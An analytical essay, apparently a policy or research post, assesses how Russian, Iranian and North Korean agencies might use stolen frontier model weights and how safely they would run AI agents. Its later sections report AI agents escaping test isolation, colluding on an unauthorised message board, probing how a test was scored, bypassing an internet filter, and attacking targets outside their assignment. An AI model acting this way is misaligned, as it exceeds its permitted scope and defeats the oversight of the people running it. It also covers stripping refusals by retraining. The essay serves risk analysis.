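Sber and Yandex are the only candidates with large enough AI programmes to benefit much, and a shortage of accelerators would limit their gains. Suppose engineers spend 30 days designing and programming a project, which then needs 70 days of computing. A model that makes the engineers five times as fast cuts their part to six days, but the computing still takes 70, so the project takes 76 days instead of 100. That is a useful gain, and it would be larger if the model also designed experiments that needed less computing.

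The weights would not show how the developer trained the model. Banerjee argues that they reveal its architecture and not much else, unless the developer trained it on internal documents, in which case the thief could question the model about the company's methods. One reader of Banerjee's post doubted that current models contain much of this information. The thief would also have to check the model's answers, because language models make things up.

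An intelligence service could benefit from research help only by giving one of the two companies the model or access to it.

### Work that a foreign provider would see

Intelligence agencies have a strong reason to run their own models, which is to keep their queries secret, but secrecy alone does not require stealing one. The SVR would not want Anthropic or Alibaba to read its questions about a foreign minister's correspondence, so it could download Qwen or Kimi K3 and run it on servers disconnected from the internet. Kimsuky appears to be doing something similar on a small scale.

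A stolen model would add something only for work that is both secret and too hard for an open model. Finding new flaws in widely used software may qualify. Difficult weapons engineering might too, although Epoch's general index and the hacking tests don't measure it. An open model is probably good enough for translation, surveillance and propaganda in all three countries.

A stolen model could become more valuable if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's own service, so the company already keeps some models closed. Russia, Iran and North Korea would keep every model they had downloaded, but those models would fall further behind with each new closed release.

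### Selling access to the public

Banerjee argues that a thief could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model. Russia has fewer accelerators than OpenAI and would use them less efficiently, so each answer would cost more to produce and customers would have no reason to buy from it.

The exception is when the developer has not released the model and no other model offers the same quality at the same price, so the thief has something customers cannot buy elsewhere. Banerjee expects the developer to respond by releasing its best model and winning the customers back through lower costs. That may not work if the developer is withholding the model because it is dangerous, since releasing it would give more people the same abilities. But a public service built on such a model would mainly attract criminals and other governments, and it would provoke a strong response.

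Russia's domestic market is a more realistic exception. Sanctions make it hard for Russian companies to buy American AI services, so Yandex could sell a stolen model there without matching OpenAI's prices. The stolen model would still compete with the Qwen and DeepSeek models that Yandex already offers on its own platform. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. Customers would choose DeepSeek for routine work. Yandex could charge more for tasks that only the stolen model could do, but few customers would have such tasks, and serving them would take scarce accelerators.

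A public service would also give the developer a chance to identify its stolen model. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase, then type that phrase into the suspected service. One employee with an account could do this in a minute.

### Selling the weights to another state

Banerjee thinks another country might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but doubts the weights are worth much when open models are only months behind. The price is a guess, since there is no known market for frontier weights. A buyer would need the hardware to run the model, which rules out many governments. Banerjee assumes only countries competing to build the most advanced AI would be interested.

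Delay would favour the buyer. If a six-month lead were worth $100 million, each month of bargaining would reduce its value by about $17 million. The buyer would want to test the files before paying, but the seller would be afraid to hand over a working copy first. Even after the sale, neither could be sure that the other would not sell the same weights to someone else.

North Korea is the most likely to try selling stolen weights, because its hackers already steal for money. But a $100 million sale would bring in only about 7% of the $1.5 billion that the FBI says they stole from the exchange Bybit alone, and they already know how to move stolen cryptocurrency. A trade might make more sense. The RGB, North Korea's military intelligence agency, could give Russia a copy of the weights in return for a few servers and help setting them up, and both countries would then have a working model. Iran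 could propose the same exchange. No public evidence shows that any of these governments has discussed such a deal, but it would give North Korea or Iran servers that are hard for them to buy, and it would cost Russia very little.

### Holding the developer to ransom

A thief could threaten to publish the weights unless the developer pays. The threat would be serious because competitors could then run the model and nobody could control who used it. Criminals already use similar methods against other companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers who got into company networks through AI software and then tried to deploy ransomware or extort their victims.

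The developer would have good reasons to refuse to pay. It could not verify that the thief had deleted every copy, and American sanctions forbid paying the RGB, the Revolutionary Guard or the GRU. A state group could pretend to be a criminal gang, but investigators might identify it, as they did when Andariel used ransomware.

Extortion would also spoil the other uses of the model. The developer would learn of the theft, warn its government and close the route the thief used. If the thief carried out the threat, every rival service would get the model for free. An agency with accelerators would therefore do better to keep the model secret and use it. Extortion makes more sense for an agency that has stolen the weights but can't run them.

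## Judging how safely each institution would run the model

An intelligence service can be very good at keeping a stolen model secret and still lack the safety discipline to keep the model from causing unintended harm. This discipline matters most with AI agents, which are models that run commands themselves and work through a task in many steps.

An institution can keep a stolen model secret and still run it unsafely. Suppose eight SVR officers keep one in a locked room and leave their phones outside. One evening they give an agent control of their access to a foreign ministry's network and go home. By morning the agent has moved through a shared email supplier into a hospital and crashed its booking system. Nobody outside the room ever learns whose agent it was, but the officers' safety discipline was poor because they set no limit on where the agent could go and left nobody watching it.

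A university laboratory could supervise the model carefully but fail to secure its weights. For example, it might test the model for a month, block its internet access and read the logs every morning. But if it lets thirty students log in to the server that holds the weights, one of them could take a copy home.

Secrecy can also conflict with safety. A log of everything an agent did is the best way to find out what went wrong, but it also records the theft and the intelligence service's targets, so a cautious service might prefer not to keep one. Warning a hacked hospital would mean admitting the break-in. A small, secret team has fewer people who might notice a problem, and it can't easily ask outside specialists to test the model. Some precautions help with both secrecy and safety. For example, keeping the servers off the internet makes it harder for someone to copy the weights and for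 an agent to escape.

### Which protections a thief gets

Stolen weights retain the model's trained refusals and the habits that developers teach agents, such as staying within a task and asking before doing something destructive. The filters, logs and monitoring staff stay with the developer.

Sber's own models have the same division. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by the GigaChat team, explains that human trainers judged example dialogues partly on safety, which affected the weights. The API, which customers' programs use to reach the model, has a "censorship filter" for inappropriate content. Sber published the weights of three of these models, and anyone who runs a downloaded copy gets the trained behaviour without the filter.

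The paper also gives a rough idea of how much the training contributes. On a test of identifying the less harmful of two answers, a small GigaChat model scored 0.552 before its training on instructions, barely better than guessing, and 0.759 afterwards.

An intelligence service that wants help with hacking may retrain the model to stop refusing, which can have side effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. Retraining a stolen model might therefore also weaken behavior the host wanted to keep, such as staying within the assigned network.

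The host also misses the developer's later fixes. When a developer discovers that its agents sometimes ignore a certain kind of limit, it can retrain them or add a filter. The stolen copy keeps the fault, and its host may not learn of it until an agent causes trouble.

### A checklist for outsiders

Few outsiders will ever inspect one of these institutions, but they can look for six kinds of public evidence.

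| What to look for | Good evidence | What doesn't count for much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published tests | Results on dangerous abilities and on agents that exceed their instructions | High scores for knowledge, or a promise to test |
| Limits on access and tools | Rules on who may use the model and which networks it can reach | A guarded building |
| Monitoring | Logs that someone outside the project reads | Logs that nobody reads |
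| Incident reports | Dated accounts of the institution's own failures | A claim that nothing has gone wrong |
| Staff able to stop a run | A record of stopping one despite the cost | An ethics officer with no authority |
| A regulator or customers who can complain | Someone who can fine the host or take business elsewhere | An email address |

Google (2026) describes both large-scale automated tests and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This is a company's account of itself, but outsiders can learn from it what to ask about. How much they can infer from missing evidence depends on what the host usually publishes. A company that publishes pages of test results but leaves out safety has probably given it low priority or found something it would rather not publish. The GRU publishes nothing about its computers, so outsiders can infer very little from the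 lack of information about AI safety.

### What Sber and Yandex have published

Sber's published tests provide little evidence about safety. The model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* has a section headed "Alignment", a word that AI researchers often use for making a model behave as its developers intend. The section lists the stages of training and attributes better chat results and instruction following to the last one. None of the card's 15 tests of the finished model is a dedicated safety test, even though Sber had made the model much better at acting on its own. The model's score on TAU2-bench, which tests how well it uses software tools to serve customers, rose from 41.87 to 68.71.

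*GigaChat Family* reports a harmlessness score of 0.948 for GigaChat 2 MAX and 0.931 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scores fit a test with 58 questions, so the two models were one question apart. Mixtral, an older open-weight model from Mistral, had the best score among the better-known models, at 0.966. A test this short can't show that one model is safer than another, and recognising a harmless answer is much easier than behaving well inside a real network.

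Sber's newer *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* has less impressive results on the MERA leaderboard. It ranked 22nd overall, but 27th on the same kind of test and 65th on a test of ethical judgement.

Both companies were among the founding signatories of AI Alliance Russia's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021), according to the Alliance's announcement. Both also belong to the Alliance, an industry association. The code had more than 900 signatories by 2025, according to Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice*.

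The code covers several items on the checklist. Signatories should assess risks, supervise their systems, tell users about break-ins and appoint an ethics officer. It also has a clause on controlling AI that improves itself. But joining is voluntary, and the Alliance provides the secretariat for the commission that oversees the code. An outside risk assessment is only "encouraged" in special cases, and only if it doesn't endanger trade secrets. People need to be able to cancel an AI system's decisions only "where reasonably applicable". In TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*, an expert criticised this wording because nobody had set criteria for it.

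In March 2024, after a series of presidential orders, the Alliance added a declaration with more specific advice for chatbots and similar services, according to ITMO News. Under the Russian text, developers should test a service thoroughly before launch, monitor it afterwards, have experts from several fields check its output and try to break into it, and provide an address for complaints. They should also publish any problems they find that matter to users. If Sber and Yandex did all of this and published the results, they would meet much of the checklist. But this declaration is voluntary too, and the English page for AI Alliance Russia's *Declaration on responsible use of generative AI* lists only ten signatories.

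None of these commitments would cover a model that Sber ran for the SVR. The code and the declaration apply only to civilian AI. Even AI Alliance Russia's *Declaration on responsible export of AI technologies and software based on them*, which the Alliance wrote with the state's export-control service, excludes military work. It would not cover a transfer of model weights from Russian intelligence to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

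Sber's board also adopted its own principles, promising AI that is "secure, governable and controllable as much as possible", according to EWDN's *Sber adopts artificial intelligence ethics principles*. The aim is reasonable, but outsiders can't check whether Sber follows it.

Yandex offers stronger evidence on security. Its *AI / ML Security* programme pays outsiders to report flaws in Alice and its other AI services, with the amount depending on severity. The programme excludes "ethical issues", though, so someone who got Alice to give dangerous advice might earn nothing.

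In January 2023 somebody posted about 45 gigabytes of Yandex's source code online. Yandex called it a leak rather than a hack, reviewed the code, and admitted publicly that parts of it broke the company's own rules. The episode gives little reason to trust Yandex to keep secrets, but the company's response is fairly good evidence of honesty. Although managers had little choice about admitting the leak, they could have said less about what was in the files.

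### What Russian law requires in 2026

Russia came close to requiring safety tests this year. An early draft of its AI law would have required operators to test their systems for uses that break Russian law, and federal agencies to check the security of "trusted" models, according to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*. The version parliament adopted on 8 July omits the trusted category and the planned liability rules, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Vladimir Putin signed it later that month, as Interfax reported in *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

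Russia's AI law applies to general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) names GigaChat and YandexGPT as examples. The law's main provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. Developers can apply for "sovereign" or "national" status for their models, which brings state support and access to government customers.

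That status comes with some useful duties. According to Denuo, the developer must protect the model, write rules for operating, updating and retiring it, and document its limitations. The law doesn't list the protective measures, so how well the model is protected will depend largely on later regulations. The government will also check that a model complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". An official could use that check to reject a chatbot's answer about the war in Ukraine, but it would not show whether an agent might enter a network it shouldn't.

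A company with a stolen model could avoid these duties by not applying for official status, which it would be unlikely to seek for a model it was hiding. *Ten Ideas for a Draft Law on Safe Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2026) describes a separate bill that might go further. The bill comes from a working group in parliament's upper house and includes provisions on safety and on people's right to refuse AI.

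Because Sber is a bank, the central bank also regulates it. In July 2025 the central bank sent financial firms a code advising them to check the quality of their AI regularly and let clients refuse to deal with it, according to the Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025). The code is advisory and deals with clients, who would not know if fifty Sber engineers used a stolen model to write software.

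Both companies are therefore much safer hosts for a public service than for a secret one. If a public service behaved strangely, millions of users would notice, journalists would write about it, and business customers could leave. Most of that pressure disappears in a closed facility. The engineers' working habits would still help somewhat, because people who run a large service already watch for faults, limit who can change the system and know how to shut part of it down at any hour.

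### Iranian and North Korean bodies

No known public document describes how the IRGC, Iran's intelligence ministry or Iran's military universities test or supervise AI models. The Persian-language models that Sharif University trained before the air strike have no known safety tests either. Iran and North Korea both belong to UNESCO, whose members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, but the recommendation isn't binding and isn't evidence of what either country does.

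Sharif would still have been a more careful host than this lack of documents suggests. Its engineers ran a service for organisations that could complain, and they had kept several backups of the software. If the Guard borrowed these engineers, it would get their skills, but they would probably lose the authority to stop an operation or make a commander delay it for another week of testing.

In January 2020 one of the Guard's air-defence crews shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied responsibility for three days. Its aviation authority later blamed a misaligned radar and an operator who fired without permission. Missiles are very different from language models, but the accident is relevant because one person could act without approval and officials at first concealed what had happened.

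Hackers linked to the Guard have also been careless about whom they hit. In late 2023 they broke into industrial controllers in several countries because the equipment was made in Israel. CISA, the American cyber agency, counted at least 75 compromised devices. A rural water scheme in Ireland lost its supply for two days, though the Guard had no obvious reason to target the households there. An AI agent told to "attack Israeli controllers" could repeat this mistake much faster.

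North Korea's RGB has published no safety document either. The Fountain of Wisdom chatbot had a filter, so somebody at Kim Il Sung University thought about controlling what users could get from a model, but that isn't evidence of how the RGB would control an agent.

The RGB reports directly to Kim Jong Un, which would make it hard to stop a run. Collins writes that its reports to him are called "No. 1 reporting unit" reports, and that Kim told its staff in 2015 that they worked on the "most difficult and dangerous" front. An officer who halted an operation that Kim was following might have to explain the decision to Kim, and would have no independent courts, free press or paying customers to support him.

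### What the services' malware did

These services publish so little that their past operations are better evidence of how they handle risky software. Three attacks are well documented because victims, foreign governments and security companies investigated them at length.

In May 2017 North Korean hackers released **WannaCry**, a program that encrypted a computer's files and demanded $300 or more to unlock them. It spread by itself through a flaw in Windows, and within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, where the health service lost an estimated 19,000 appointments and £92 million. It also hit universities and petrol stations in China, North Korea's main trading partner, and about 1,000 computers at Russia's interior ministry.

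The hackers earned perhaps $140,000 in the first months. They had set up the payments so badly that they could hardly tell which victims had paid. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, slowed the outbreak by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. If the hackers wanted money, they made very little for the enormous damage they caused, some of it to countries whose goodwill North Korea needs.

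**NotPetya.** A month later the GRU's Unit 74455 planted a destructive program in an update of M.E.Doc, accounting software that Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes. The choice of M.E.Doc suggests that Ukraine was the target, but foreign companies with offices there used it too. Once inside a company, the program spread automatically using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. American prosecutors put the losses of three victims, including a Pennsylvania hospital group, at nearly $1 billion, and the White House estimated the worldwide total at more than $10 billion. Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, reported an attack the same day.

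**SolarWinds.** The SVR's operation also began with a software update, but its hackers were much more selective. By Nevo's figures, they followed up in just over 1% of the 18,000 organisations that received the backdoor. The White House's February 2021 count was lower, at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly 0.6%. The backdoor did not spread by itself. It lay idle for up to two weeks before contacting its controllers, who could switch it off in networks that didn't interest them.

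The SVR showed this restraint to protect itself rather than others, since each extra network it entered was another chance to be caught. Its secrecy also limited the damage, but thousands of organisations still had a backdoor to remove. The SVR would probably be careful with an AI agent that might expose it, but it might worry less about one that did damage without leaving a trace.

### How far malware predicts the handling of AI agents

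The best reason to use these cases is that they involved the same kind of decision. The GRU's Unit 74455 had to decide whether to release a program that would spread on its own and could not be reliably recalled. It might one day have to decide whether to let an AI agent choose its own route through a foreign network. The unit's hackers have faced few consequences for releasing the program. The United States charged some of them in 2020, but none has stood trial.

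NotPetya was less clearly an accident. The GRU may have wanted to frighten foreign companies out of Ukraine, or not have cared what happened to them. If so, the attack is evidence of indifference to bystanders rather than poor control. The harm to outsiders may be much the same either way, but an organisation that merely lacks control might welcome better tools for limiting its agents, while one that doesn't care wouldn't use them.

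The spread of a program doesn't by itself prove that its developers were indifferent to the harm it could do, either. Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site and also infected about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran. Its developers failed to contain it, but they had prepared for that by programming it to do damage only where it found a particular arrangement of equipment, so most of those infections were harmless.

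The cases are also old, and both the GRU and North Korea have shown more restraint since. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russian hackers had confined their destructive programs to particular networks inside Ukraine, unlike in 2017. But when Russia attacked the satellite company Viasat on the day of the invasion, about 5,800 German wind turbines lost their remote monitoring. In 2023 North Korean hackers tampered with software from 3CX, a phone-system company that claimed 600,000 business customers. The security company Kaspersky found the most capable part of their malware on fewer than ten machines, and thought the hackers were especially interested in cryptocurrency firms. The SVR took the same selective approach with SolarWinds.

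A worm follows the same instructions every time, so its developers can release it in a test network first and see roughly how it spreads. An agent may take a different route each time, so even repeated clean tests don't guarantee that the next run will be safe. However, an agent can stop and ask for permission, and its operator can read what it is doing. A careful service could make an agent safer than a worm by requiring approval before it enters each new network, but this slows the agent down, so a careless service would switch the requirement off.

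NotPetya is moderate evidence that the GRU would accept harm to bystanders, but weak evidence that it couldn't control an agent if it wanted to. WannaCry is better evidence about the competence of North Korea's hackers, who couldn't collect their ransoms properly, though the 3CX attack suggests that they have improved. SolarWinds is fairly good evidence that the SVR can limit an operation when secrecy requires it.

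### The developers' failures in 2026

A fair assessment compares these hosts with real developers, which make mistakes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that responsible-AI practice is not keeping pace with deployment. The two best-known American developers both lost control of agents this year.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site where Sber publishes its models, between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that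 its own agents were probably responsible.

Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic made a similar admission on 30 July. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, and a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in a training run bypassed a filter on internet lookups and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

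These companies employ some of the world's leading specialists in controlling AI. If they can wrongly believe for a week that their agents are isolated, a colonel's assurance that his model is "on a closed network" deserves some doubt.

A stolen copy might also behave worse than the developer's own service. Britain's AISI tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without the company's filters for hacking requests, roughly as a thief would run it. The Next Web reported that in 29.2% of simulated runs the model, without being asked, completed an attack through a software supplier on targets outside its assignment. An older OpenAI model did so in 6.3% of runs. The GRU also used a software supplier to launch NotPetya.

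The strongest argument in the hosts' favor is that they would use the model much less, and so have far fewer chances to cause an accident. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a year and one in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, causing 100 accidents. A spy service with ten times that accident rate would have only two if it ran 2,000 tasks. Those two might be worse, because a developer's agents mostly start in test environments, while a spy service's agents would start inside a foreign government's systems.

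An air-gapped host, whose servers have no connection to any outside network, poses even fewer risks. If the GRU used an air-gapped model only to translate stolen emails, the model could hardly repeat the Hugging Face incident. The remaining risks would be that someone believed a wrong translation or that staff carried files out by hand. The second risk is real, since Stuxnet is thought to have entered its isolated target on a USB stick, but it depends on a person making a mistake. However, the hacking units want a frontier model mostly for breaking into networks, which requires a connection to them.

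The developers have a clearer advantage in how they responded to their failures. OpenAI published a technical report and let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and in late September Reuters reported that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions cost money and delayed products, so they are better evidence than any code of ethics. Journalists, customers and American politicians were also pressing the company for answers.

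No candidate has a public record of stopping a valuable AI project because it was unsafe. Sber and Yandex come closest to having the people and routines to do so, and the SVR has at least shown that it can act with restraint. The public record gives less reason to expect restraint from the GRU, the Guard or the RGB. But the risk of an accident depends as much on the job as on the host. A GRU unit that uses the model to translate emails on an isolated server is less likely to cause an accident than skilled Sber engineers who connect the same model to the internet and leave it running overnight.
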